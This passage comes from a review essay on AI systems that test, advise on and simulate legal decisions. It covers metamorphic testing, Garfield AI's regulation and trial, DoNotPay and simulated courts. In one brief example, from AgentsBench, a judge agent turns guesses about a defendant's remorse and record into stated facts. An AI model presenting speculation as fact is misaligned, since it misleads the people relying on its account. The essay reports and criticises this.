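The names test checks for bias, since a language model may respond to a name that suggests a sex or an ethnic group. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses a similar design, changing details such as a defendant's gender while keeping the facts of the case fixed. A separate test should check whether the order of the file affects the decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave model judges appeal cases that had divided human judges, and varied the order of the arguments to see whether position alone affected the decision. A tester could do the same with the tiler's and the customer's papers.

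The defects and deadline tests are easier to assess by applying them to programs with known faults.

| How the program decides | Defects test | Deadline test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a text as "written" | £3,300 to £3,200 | £3,300 to £4,800 | Passes both |
| Insists on a letter | £3,300 to £3,200 | £4,800 to £4,800 | Passes both |
| Accepts a text but ignores the deadline | £3,300 to £3,200 | £3,300 to £3,300 | Passes both |
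| Accepts a text but misreads the price as £4,700 | £3,200 to £3,100 | £3,200 to £4,700 | Passes both |
| Accepts a text but deducts the defects twice | £1,800 to £1,600 | £1,800 to £4,800 | Fails defects |
| Accepts a text but only after day 14 | £4,800 to £4,800 | £4,800 to £3,300 | Fails both |

The tests catch the double deduction and the reversed deadline. They miss the ignored deadline and also the wrong price, because it shifts both awards equally. They would also miss an invented precedent if the program cited it in both versions.

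A stricter deadline test would move the signed letter from day 12 to day 15 and require the award to rise by £1,500, which would catch the program that ignores the deadline. But this test is valid only if the 14-day limit binds the customer, and under consumer law it may not. The weaker test is valid either way. In general, a metamorphic test catches more errors when its author writes more law into it, but the author may get that law wrong.

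*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a change to the input can accidentally alter its meaning, and that a failed test of a language model does not show where the fault lies. For example, if a tester raises the amount claimed for defects to £1,600 in the claim form but leaves it at £1,500 in the repair quotation, the file now contains a factual dispute, and a different award may be reasonable. Models can also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should first run the unchanged case several times.

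### When the rule has two readings

The program that accepts a text and the one that requires a letter both pass every test, but their awards differ by £1,500. Metamorphic tests cannot show which program is right, because each is internally consistent. An answer key cannot show this either if its author simply picked one reading.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied this problem using Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized. A transitional provision let some firms keep that status until March 2018, but its wording left unclear whether they then got a further three-year grace period. Bae wrote a program that assumed they did not and compared its results with listed firms' disclosures. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the disclosures matched the program's results in 130 of them. This is useful evidence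 of how firms applied the rule, but firms can share a mistake about the law, and Bae does not treat the question as settled. Bae also notes that Synedrion's developers did not ask whether their tests encode one reading of the law.

Such choices are common when people turn law into code. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes three experienced coders who separately encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 per cent matched in meaning. A program then repeats its author's choice in every case, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with an unlawful formula for welfare debts. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) reports that certified vote-counting software in New South Wales applied a faulty reading of an ambiguous law and changed the result of a council election.

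Software can at least find the disagreement. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares different models' encodings of the same European rules and searches for facts on which the encodings give different results. Some differences are plain errors, as when one model turned a rule about who must prove something into an extra condition. Others come from open legal questions, which an expert can recognise from the facts found. For the tiler, the search would produce a case in which a text message was sent within 14 days.

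### What interpretation demands

*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes what a judge must do before any rule is ready to encode. The judge must find the version of the statute in force at the time and decide whether a special law displaces the general one. A consumer statute, for example, applies only if the judge classifies the customer as a consumer. If the wording is unclear, the judge looks for the legislature's purpose in the preparatory papers and must check whether parliament changed the bill after they were written.

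Earlier cases need a different kind of work. A search tool can find a case, but someone still has to identify the reasoning on which the decision depended, its *ratio decidendi*. Only that reasoning can bind later courts, and judges do not label it in their judgments. Suppose a court once accepted an email as written notice. If the reason was that the recipient could keep and reread the email, the decision also covers the tiler's text message. But if the court accepted it because those parties had always dealt with each other by email, the decision helps the customer only if the two had usually communicated by text.

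Words such as "reasonable" and "fair" are harder still, because legislators use them to leave the decision to the judge. Linna and Linna argue that extra agents cannot solve this, since such words do not break down into well-defined factors. *Closing the Loop* (2026) similarly distinguishes deadlines, tax sums and eligibility rules, which a program can verify, from standards such as reasonableness. It adds that a program may still check the form of an open-ended analysis, such as whether it discusses every right at stake. In the tiler's case, a program could reject a draft that considered only one meaning of "written".

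Linna and Linna make a legal argument without experiments, and some of their remarks about what language models cannot do are probably out of date. They also do not cover contracts, so their analysis applies directly to the consumer-law question but only by analogy to the notice clause. Even if a better model produced more skilful arguments for both readings of "written", the main difficulty would remain, because someone would still have to choose one and take responsibility for the choice.

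They are optimistic about small consumer claims over defective goods, up to roughly €10,000. In these cases, a language model could extract the facts and fixed rules could decide the outcome, with a person checking both if a party objects. The tiler's claim shows where that check could fail. A system like SOLAR would record "the notice is written" among the extracted facts, next to the date and the price, and a reviewer could approve it as routine data even though it is the legal ruling that decides the case. A safer design would leave that entry open, calculate both outcomes (£3,300 and £4,800), and put the question to the adjudicator with each side's argument.

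## Garfield AI and other systems that give legal advice

A legal adviser usually starts with one person's account of a problem, whereas an adjudicator has papers from both sides. That account tends to leave out facts that matter, so the adviser has to ask for them. Developers of advice systems have therefore copied the way a law firm handles a new client, with separate agents for intake (the first interview), research, drafting and review.

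### Research systems modelled on a law firm

ChatLaw, a Chinese system that Cui, Ning and colleagues first released in 2023, follows a standard operating procedure taken from law-firm practice. One agent questions the user and organises the facts, another looks up statutes and cases, and others draft the advice and edit it into a final report. Liu and colleagues say that dividing the work this way lets a model concentrate on one job at a time. ChatLaw's developers report that its model beat GPT-4 by 7.73 per cent in accuracy on LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks, and by 11 points on China's qualifying exam for lawyers. But those tests measure the specially trained model that the agents use, so they provide little evidence of whether dividing up the consultation helped.

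LawLuo (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2024) has four agents. A receptionist agent passes the client to a suitable lawyer agent, which holds the conversation and asks about anything vague. A secretary agent writes up the consultation, and a boss agent assesses it. Sun, Dai and colleagues report that LawLuo outperformed single models, including GPT-4, on the accuracy of its legal knowledge, the usefulness of its advice and how much its language resembled a lawyer's. Sounding like a lawyer is a doubtful advantage, since it will make wrong answers harder for a client to question.

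Developers often prompt agents to cite only the law they have looked up, but agents may not follow the prompt. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eleven agents that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act and instead enforces this limit through the agents' tools. A program first divides the Act into sections and links each rule to its provisos, the conditions that qualify it. For each question, search agents collect the relevant passages and follow the links to include any provisos. Two advocate agents, which have no search tool, then argue for the worker and the employer. They must cite and quote a collected passage for every claim. Because they could still invent a reference from memory, a conventional program checks that each cited passage is among those collected and that the quotation matches word for word.

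Before release, each claim gets a trust score:

trust = 0.35v + 0.25f + 0.20p + 0.20c

Here v is the share of cited passages that are in the collection, f is the share of quotations that match, p reflects how the search found the passages, and c is the advocate agent's own confidence. The formula has no term for whether the passage supports the claim, so an agent can quote the right section perfectly, misread it, and still get a high score. If p is 0.8 and c is 0.9, such a claim scores 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.94.

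Human judgement enters through the threshold. A legal reviewer labelled a sample of n claims as faithful to the Act or not. The system then uses the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.10,

where R(τ) is the rate of wrongly accepted claims in the sample. With 99 claims, that rate could be at most about 9.1 per cent. The method, conformal risk control, keeps the expected rate on new questions below 10 per cent, provided that they resemble the sample. The measured rate was 8.1 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent when a language model decided what to accept.

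Faria and colleagues tested LabourCrew on 500 questions in Bangla, using GPT-4o-mini for the agents. Taking the search tool away from the advocate agents cut unsupported claims from 6.4 to 1.2 per cent. Part of that drop follows from how unsupported claims were defined, because the system could not verify genuine passages that the advocates had found themselves and that were not in the shared collection. The checking agents seem to matter more than the debate. Removing the agent that audits claims lowered the share of citations passing the final checks from 99.1 to 84.2 per cent, while removing the employer's advocate lowered it only to 97.8. This measure favours the auditing agent, though, and removing any one of these agents made little difference to a separate score for whether answers addressed the question.

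Two people, only one of them an expert in labour law, rated a sample of LabourCrew's answers for correctness and gave an average of 4.61 out of 5. This is the closest available figure to the share of questions that LabourCrew answered correctly, which none of these figures measures. LabourCrew released an opinion on 99 per cent of the questions, but it needs only one accepted claim to release an opinion. A worker could therefore get an opinion that correctly explains a right but omits the exception that removes it. Faria and colleagues warn that a well-cited claim can still be wrong and that non-experts may mistake a released opinion for an official ruling.

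### How Garfield handles a debt claim

Garfield AI is a law firm that already has paying clients. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a physicist, built it to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process in England and Wales. In the podcast interview *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (The Geek in Review, 2025), Young says the idea came from his brother-in-law, a plumber whose customers sometimes did not pay.

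Suppose the tiler uses Garfield to recover the £4,800. The tiler uploads the invoice and the contract, and Garfield extracts the parties, dates and sums. It checks that the claim is small enough and not too old, and that the contract has no arbitration clause. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it also checks the public register to see whether company debtors are solvent. The tiler can then send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the customer still does not pay, Garfield drafts the claim and sends it to the court electronically once the tiler approves it.

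If the customer does not reply, Garfield helps the tiler apply for a default judgment. If the customer admits the debt and asks for time to pay, it helps the tiler respond. If the customer defends the claim, it helps the tiler through compulsory telephone mediation. It then prepares the file of documents for trial, a written argument and a note on what to expect in court, but its help ends before the trial begins.

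Clients pay for each step they use, not a subscription or a percentage of the debt. LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm* lists the price of filing a claim as £50. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, the firm's own podcast, Young says the firm keeps its fees, where possible, within the amount a winner can recover from the loser. This pricing addresses the main economic obstacle to hiring a lawyer for a small claim.

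Garfield is more like the hybrid tax systems than a team of agents in discussion. In another interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, Young and Long describe a rule-based program that controls several language models. The models work in parallel to decide how the user's message affects different parts of the claim. Ordinary code, rather than a model, applies the £10,000 limit and the time limits. Garfield then shows the user its interpretation of the claim and asks for corrections. For testing, another language model plays customers with a small debt and customers with a different problem, and the team checks whether Garfield tells them apart. Long says that testing took longer than building. Young told Legal Futures that the firm can measure the quality of its results mathematically, but he gave no error rate.

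### What the regulator required

Garfield needed permission because it conducts litigation, which English law reserves to authorised people and firms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, examined it for eight months and announced the approval in May 2025. The SRA says it sought reassurance about quality checks, client confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Garfield cannot propose case law, because the SRA considers the risk of hallucination high there. It needs the client's approval for each step. The firm also had to supervise claims more closely during the launch.

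The ban on case law is a sensible compromise for routine debts. It prevents the system from citing invented cases, the most notorious kind of legal hallucination, but would also exclude any real precedent on whether a text message counts as "written notice". Client approval is a limited safeguard because the tiler can confirm that the text arrived on day 12, but probably does not know what "written" means in law or whether consumer law overrides the clause.

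Under the SRA's statement, named solicitors are answerable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect clients. A client can complain to the firm if Garfield misses a deadline, and can claim compensation if the mistake was negligent and caused a loss. The firm cannot defend itself by blaming the software. The law firm Foot Anstey warns in *Garfield AI's first court victory* that lawyers who rely on AI without adequate supervision risk professional negligence claims.

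When a Law Gazette journalist asked Garfield's chatbot why it had become a lawyer, it replied that it was only an assistant and could not give legal advice. Yet Garfield reads a client's papers, checks whether there is a claim and recommends the next step, which is legal advice in any ordinary sense. The disclaimer matters little while a regulated firm is responsible for the work, but it could confuse clients about what they have paid for.

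Regulation also protects the client better than it protects the other side. Garfield acts for the person claiming the money, and the customer who receives the tiler's letter gets no adviser. Most defendants do not respond in time and lose by default. Young argues that defendants benefit from receiving properly prepared claims, and the letters disclose that Garfield is an AI system. Young also says on the firm's podcast that some businesses now give Garfield every invoice that is overdue by a set period, and that others are working through six years of old debts. Cheaper claims will recover money that people owe, but will probably also lead to more default judgments against people who had a defence.

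### The £7,000 trial

In June 2026 Garfield announced its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Garfield prepared the letter before the claim, the court papers, the answer to the defendant's counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial file. Taquidir decided not to represent herself at the hearing, and Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li.

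The defendant also had solicitors and a barrister. After a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court with several witnesses, the judge awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that she paid about £400 in AI fees but does not give her barrister's fee.

Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that Garfield had won without any lawyer overseeing the work before trial. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* said instead that no lawyer had handled that work. The second claim may be true if it means that software wrote the drafts, but the first is doubtful. In May 2025 Young, a solicitor, told The Geek in Review, "I'm checking everything". He planned to move later to checking samples, focusing mostly on defended cases, and Taquidir's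 case was defended and had a counterclaim. Young also asked a barristers' chambers for names, from which Taquidir chose Li. The public record does not show how closely he or anyone else checked Taquidir's papers, but the claim that no lawyer oversaw the work does not fit the firm's own account of its supervision.

The case is also limited evidence of how good Garfield is. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that the judgment is unreported, so most of what is known comes from Garfield. Li told Legal Futures that the dispute depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. That made witnesses important, and a human questioned them. The result still shows that Garfield's court papers were good enough to support a contested trial, which is a harder test than a claim the defendant never answers. Li called them "more than sufficient", according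 to Legal Cheek.

The firm says that users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year. Those totals do not give a success rate, because they do not separate lost, abandoned and unfinished claims. They also do not show how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary reminder.

Young's plan to concentrate on defended cases may involve more work than he expects. He told The Geek in Review that defendants contest about 2 to 5 per cent of small claims, but the share was about 14 per cent in late 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. That figure covers all County Court claims, so Garfield's share may be lower, but 2 to 5 per cent looks more like the share that reaches trial. An undefended claim can also be wrong, and nobody on the other side will point out the error.

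### DoNotPay and advertising without evidence

DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to produce legal documents and help people sue without hiring anyone. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not retained lawyers to check its legal features. The Commission's order, finalised in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also prohibits the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

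The two companies made similar promises but were regulated very differently. The SRA examined Garfield before most clients could use it and made solicitors responsible for the results. The Federal Trade Commission acted years after DoNotPay's launch, over what the company had told customers. Its order did not ban the service or decide whether software can practise law, and a company could comply by advertising more modestly without improving its poor answers.

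### Who may give legal advice

Most US states forbid anyone but a licensed lawyer to apply the law to another person's problem. Breaking this rule is called the unauthorised practice of law. The boundaries vary between states, but providing general information or blank forms is usually allowed. California also prohibits lawyers from delegating legal practice to AI. In the interview with Young and Long, Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, said she could not imagine any US jurisdiction approving a service like Garfield soon.

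The rule is different in England, where the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities, including conducting litigation, to authorised people, but giving legal advice is not one of them. Garfield therefore needed a licence to run the tiler's claim, but a chatbot that only advises the customer to offer £3,300 does not need one. The SRA has since authorised another AI-enabled firm, LawFairy, and told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that it had treated LawFairy like any other law firm.

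One argument for relaxing the American rules is that most people with a small claim have no lawyer, so a chatbot often replaces a guess or no advice at all. Young cites surveys that put uncollected small debts in England at between £6 billion and more than £23 billion a year. He also argues that if no regulated service exists, people will use general chatbots and get worse results. Upsolve, a US non-profit organisation, made a related argument for letting people who are not lawyers give advice. It wanted to train them to advise New Yorkers on answering debt-collection suits, and argued that the state's ban on such advice violated free speech. A federal judge temporarily stopped New York from enforcing the ban against Upsolve in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in September 2025 and sent the case back for reconsideration under a less demanding test. Upsolve's programme would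 have helped defendants, whom Garfield does not advise.

The argument against these systems is that a layperson cannot spot a wrong answer. A client may never learn that a claim they abandoned was a good one. Faria and colleagues cite a 2024 audit that found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of responses from commercial legal research tools, though newer models may do better. Those tools are meant for lawyers, who can look up a suspicious case, while a layperson may not know that these systems can invent cases. Wrong advice can also leave someone worse off than no advice, for instance if it leads them to reject a fair settlement or put false material before a court.

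These arguments support different rules for different tasks. Software that calculates a deadline or completes a standard claim form can be tested in advance, and it greatly helps people without lawyers. Advice to give up a claim or reject an offer depends on judgement, and the client is unlikely to notice a mistake. A licence like Garfield's lets the service operate while keeping a solicitor and an insurer responsible, but it works only if the service is actually supervised. A complete ban would protect people from bad software but leave many of them using a general chatbot with no solicitor or insurer responsible for its advice.

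### Lawsuits and privilege

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled, and helped her write many court filings that the insurer had to answer. Its claims include abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. Nippon Life was the user's opponent. A user who sues over bad advice faces different problems, because general chatbots come with terms that disclaim responsibility and the user must show that the answer caused the loss.

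A user's conversation with a chatbot may also become evidence. Privilege is the rule that lets a person keep certain legal communications from an opponent or a court. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had made with Anthropic's Claude while preparing his defence. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms gave the defendant no expectation of confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

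The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman representing herself in a civil case. The court relied on the work-product rule, which protects material a party prepares for litigation, and treated ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person to whom she had disclosed her thoughts. The two decisions concern different kinds of case, and neither binds courts nationwide. Still, a person without a lawyer cannot safely assume that a chatbot conversation is private.

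In England, Slaughter and May identify *Munir*, a 2026 decision of the Upper Tribunal, as the first published judgment to comment on AI and privilege. The tribunal said that putting client documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and so waives privilege. The case for protecting messages to Garfield is stronger because the client is writing to a law firm. A court might still have to decide whether an exchange that no solicitor reads counts as a communication with a lawyer.

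The risk is smaller in an English small claim, where each side normally hands over only the documents it relies on. But the tiler might ask a public chatbot whether a text message is "written notice" and add that both sides had always treated texts as binding. If that conversation reached the court, it would be evidence for the customer's reading of the contract.

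## Simulated courts with judge and party agents

Garfield prepares one side of a claim and leaves the decision to a human judge. Researchers, mostly in China, have built simulated courts in which agents play the judge and the opposing parties, argue a real past case and produce a judgment. The researchers compare that judgment with the real court's. This makes simulated courts a form of legal judgment prediction, an older research task in which a program predicts a court's decision from a description of the case.

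Two systems from 2024 became models for later work. *AgentsCourt* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses agents that debate a case, search for relevant law and then refine the decision. On 420 Chinese judgments, its clearest gain over earlier methods was in citing the right legal articles. *AgentCourt* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on the lawyers. Its lawyer agents argued 1,000 civil cases and stored useful statutes, arguments and precedents after each one. This practice raised GPT-4o-mini's score on 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges from 52.4 to 64.5 per cent.

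In one of Chen, Fan and colleagues' examples, a shipping contract case, the practised agent represented the plaintiff and won $27,509.40 plus costs. It then represented the defendant in the same case, against an unpractised agent, and defeated every claim. The result seems to have depended on which side had the better advocate, which should worry anyone who wants a judge agent to decide real disputes, although Chen, Fan and colleagues present it as evidence of balanced skill. This is only one case, but the risk is greater if developers reward agents for winning.

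### A civil trial in five stages

*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation most like a small claim. It uses 100 Chinese civil cases, each with a complaint, a defence, evidence, a statement of facts and the real judgment, which no agent sees. One agent plays the judge, one the plaintiff and one the defendant. The parties have no separate lawyers, so each party agent both gives its account and argues the law.

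1. **Pre-trial procedure.** The judge agent opens the hearing, checks who the parties are and asks whether they want a different judge.
2. **Investigation.** The plaintiff agent states its claims, the defendant agent responds and the judge agent identifies the disputed issues. The plaintiff agent then presents each piece of evidence and explains what it should prove. The defendant agent can object, and the judge agent can ask questions.
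3. **Debate.** The parties argue about liability, the law and the remedy. The judge agent can order a further round on anything unresolved.
4. **Final statements.** Each party makes its closing remarks.
5. **Judgment.** The judge agent writes the decision.

Each agent has a role description and a strategy. The judge agent's strategy is to find facts and assess compensation, while the defendant agent tries to avoid or reduce liability. Within a stage, agents can use the dialogue so far. After the investigation and the debate, a summary model condenses the record into disputed issues, findings on the evidence, responsibilities and important figures. Later stages use these summaries because a full transcript would be long and repetitive. The party agents can search a library of more than 17,000 legal provisions during the debate, and the judge agent can search it before giving judgment. The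 judge agent also receives the facts that the real court established.

The summaries are a weak point. If a summary of the tiler's case recorded that the customer "complained about defects" but omitted the text message and the date, the judge agent could not decide the notice question properly. On 30 of the cases, replacing only the summary model with a much smaller one lowered the total score from 5.47 to 5.00.

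### The civil results and the model that marked them

A language model, Kimi-K2.5, marked each simulated judgment by comparing it with the real one. The total score is

S = 0.35c + 0.20l + 0.25q + 0.10b + 0.10m

where c is the match with the real conclusion, l the division of liability between the right parties, q the accuracy of the amounts, b the legal basis and m the handling of several parties or claims. The marks appear to be out of ten. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a model that wrote a judgment directly from the facts, and the second is for the same model as judge in the simulated trial.

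| | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 5.31, 5.25 | 4.86, 5.15 | 5.15, 5.46 |
| Division of liability | 5.44, 5.86 | 5.26, 5.71 | 5.55, 5.96 |
| Amounts | 4.45, 4.47 | 3.77, 4.21 | 4.15, 4.45 |
| Legal basis | 5.54, 5.60 | 5.12, 5.25 | 5.34, 5.59 |
| Several parties or claims | 4.98, 5.05 | 4.78, 5.06 | 4.94, 5.34 |
| Total | 5.11, 5.19 | 4.68, 5.03 | 4.98, 5.31 |

Scores for dividing liability improved most consistently, rising by 0.41 to 0.45 points for all three models. This is plausibly because the parties argue during the trial about who is responsible for what, before the judge agent starts writing. Gains in ruling on several parties or claims varied more, from 0.07 points for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.40 for GLM. Amounts remained the weakest category, which is discouraging for small claims, where the parties often care most about the amount.

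These gains are small, and Chen, Li and colleagues give no margins of error. The same Kimi-K2.5 set-up scored 5.19 on all 100 cases and 5.47 on the subset of 30, so the choice of cases changed the score more than three times as much as the trial did. The simulated judge could also look up statutes, while the direct version apparently worked from the facts alone. Turning off the search lowered the score by 0.38 points on the subset, so some of the gain may come from searching rather than from the trial. Only a controlled comparison with one model could settle this.

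The marking is also a problem because, in the first column, Kimi-K2.5 acted as judge, wrote the summaries and then marked the result, and a model may favour text that resembles its own. GLM still got the highest total, so any such bias did not decide the ranking. A more serious problem is that Chen, Li and colleagues did not compare the model's marks with those of lawyers.

Other studies show how much a model's ratings can differ from people's. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on a ten-point scale. The averages differed by only 0.03 points, but the standard deviation of the differences was 3.32, so the two often disagreed widely about the same piece of work. Human markers agreed with one another no better. *LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked 217 people with legal backgrounds to rate a simulation that follows a civil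 dispute from the first consultation to the appeal. They gave the judge agents 8.93 out of ten for staying in role, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 9.48, a difference larger than any gain in the table above.

Averaging over many cases reduces random marking errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the marking model gives higher marks to judgments that set out each party's responsibility neatly, and a staged trial produces more of them, the simulation will score better whether or not its decisions are better.

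### Good procedure with a poor judgment

Jia and colleagues built J1-Eval, a benchmark that scores procedure and outcome separately. It has 508 test cases covering six tasks, from legal consultations to criminal trials, and they used it to test 17 models. In the civil court, the model under test plays the judge and must take the parties' lawyers through preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision.

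GPT-4o scored 87.0 per cent for following the procedure, 28.5 per cent for the judgment and 13.9 per cent for citing the right law. Claude 3.7 scored 65.8 per cent for procedure and 21.2 per cent for the judgment. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever produced a usable judgment. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores are out of date. The gap between procedure and judgment still matters, because procedure is the part that a person without a lawyer can most easily assess. Someone who has had a turn to speak at every stage may reasonably trust the result, even though the model was far better at following the procedure than at deciding the case.

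Jia and colleagues conclude instead that weak procedure is the main obstacle, because across all the tasks models did better on outcomes than on process measures, which also include legal reasoning and citations. Some of the criminal results fit this conclusion. Claude 3.7 identified 88.4 per cent of the charges correctly but scored only 56.9 per cent for procedure. In civil cases, however, where the judge has to decide a range of claims and remedies, GPT-4o did better on procedure than on outcomes.

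### SimCourt and the experts who preferred it

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SimCourt, a simulation of criminal trials. Its agents play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. Most prepare a strategy before the trial, and agents revise their plans after each stage. They can look up legislation and similar past cases.

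Zhang, Li and colleagues tested SimCourt on 200 cases, five for each of 40 common charges, with DeepSeek-V3 running the agents. Adding the simulated trial helped most with yes-or-no decisions. It raised the share of correct decisions on whether to grant probation from 50.5 to 73.0 per cent, and on whether to impose a fine from 68.0 to 83.5 per cent. A rival method that studied similar cases without simulating a trial reached 69.0 per cent on probation, so much of that gain may be possible with less computation. The simulated trial also reduced the average error in the prison term from 41 to 35 per cent of the real sentence.

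SimCourt's prison terms were within the correct statutory range in 88 per cent of cases, but this is an easy test. The small Llama-3-8B model scored 84.5 per cent without simulating a trial, although its average error was 140 per cent of the real sentence. Simulating a trial did not always reduce errors. With the same model and tools, AgentCourt and AgentsCourt both made larger errors in the prison term than DeepSeek-V3 did alone.

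Three legal experts also compared 20 simulated trials with transcripts of the real ones, without being told which was which. They preferred the simulated judge's overall performance in 95 per cent of cases, and the simulated prosecutor's and defence lawyer's in all of them. This is better evidence than marks from a model, because people with legal training read the whole exchange. However, they were comparing generated prose with a transcript of people speaking, and could probably often tell them apart. The scoring also ignored draws, so the simulation won a case if it got one vote and the other two were draws.

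A simulated lawyer that argues more fully than the real one may not be a better advocate. In one case used to test SimCourt, the real defence lawyer accepted the prosecution's recommended ten months and asked for probation, while the simulated lawyer cited a psychiatric report and argued for no more than six months. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength of SimCourt, but the real lawyer may have had a tactical reason to accept the recommendation.

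SimCourt did worst on whether the prosecutor questioned people lawfully. On this measure, the experts preferred it in only 40 per cent of cases and recorded a draw in 45 per cent. In one trial the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and the simulated judge closed the evidence stage without ruling on whether the evidence was valid. In the real trial, the judge had a signed statement shown to the defendant, asked whether the signature was genuine, and formally accepted the evidence after reviewing it. Those steps protect the defendant, and a model that rates the trial on how well it reads could easily miss that they were left out.

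### A bench of professional and lay judges

Chinese courts sometimes have lay judges sit with professional ones. *AgentsBench* (Jiang and Yang, 2025) simulates such a bench. Each agent first proposes a sentence on its own. The agents then discuss their proposals until the presiding agent decides that they agree or they reach the limit on rounds.

The test used 500 criminal cases. The agents received the facts, the charge and the relevant legal article, so they had to predict only the length of the prison term. *Agents on the Bench* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a score of 80.98 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 86.33 per cent for the bench. These scores measure how close the predicted terms were to the real ones, not the share of terms predicted correctly. The scale is logarithmic, so even a small error lowers the score sharply. If the largest possible error were 300 months,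 a prediction four months out would score about 72 per cent.

Three legal professionals also assessed 100 outputs. They found that the GPT-4 bench took proper account of moral and social factors in 76.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 52 per cent for single-model methods. But they judged only 56.5 per cent of its decisions legally sound, about the same as for a single model, even though the system had been given the law. Discussion seems to have improved the bench's treatment of moral and social factors but not the legal soundness of its decisions.

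In a worked example from Jiang and Yang, an official had taken bribes of 28,900 yuan and obtained 300,000 yuan by fraud. The three agents proposed sentences of 60, 48 and 54 months, then agreed on 54; the real sentence was 58. The agreed figure is the average of the three proposals, and the presiding agent's original 60 was closer to the real sentence, but Jiang and Yang treat the result as a success for deliberation.

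During the discussion, one agent also began to treat guesses as mitigating facts. It first wrote that the official might be a first-time offender and may have shown remorse. In the next round, it stated that the remorse was genuine and that the official had no criminal record. The case description mentions a confession but neither remorse nor the absence of a criminal record, and none of the agents checked the claims against it.

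### Facts that a court has already found

The main weakness of this evidence is that many of the tests give the system the statement of facts from a finished judgment. The judge who wrote it had already decided which witnesses to believe and which documents mattered, and had usually presented the facts in a way that supports the conclusion. The system therefore has much less to decide than a judge, who has to establish what happened before applying the law.

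When Chen, Li and colleagues withheld the facts that the real court had established from their civil simulation, the total score on the 30 cases fell from 5.47 to 4.95. This 0.52-point drop was larger than the gain from the simulated trial for any of the three models.

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 657 Chinese civil cases. The models had to predict whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o was right on 55.8 per cent of claims when it received the court's findings of fact and 50.7 per cent when it received only a list of the parties' evidence. Always answering "fully" would have been right on 38.7 per cent. When GPT-4o was asked to work out the facts from the evidence before predicting the outcome, its accuracy rose only slightly, to 51.5 per cent.

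The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. Claude 3.5 predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 18.4 per cent of cases when the defendant's evidence came last, but in only 1.8 per cent when the plaintiff's evidence came last. The real figure was 17.2 per cent. A court using such a system could therefore change the result through the order in which it filed the same evidence.

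Even this test probably makes fact-finding look easier than it is, because the descriptions of the evidence came from the judgments, where a judge had already summarised each document and what the party offering it wanted to prove. Photographs, recordings and physical objects also lose detail when described in words. When it predicted the facts first, GPT-4o was right on 60.2 per cent of claims for unpaid labour but only 40.4 per cent of claims for injury to life, body or health, which depend more on such evidence.

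*Lawgic* (Li, Chen and Miao, 2026) uses a multi-agent system to predict the outcome of labour-dispute arbitrations from transcripts of the hearings. The system combines reasoning from precedents with reasoning from rules set out in IRAC order. Li, Chen and Miao report that it did better than several language-model baselines at predicting decisions and identifying the relevant law. Transcripts contain contradictions and digressions that a judgment leaves out, so this is a more realistic test than predicting from judgments. But a human had already run the hearing and asked the questions, so the test does not measure whether the system would notice that a question was missing, such as one about an earlier message.

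### Agreement with a past judgment

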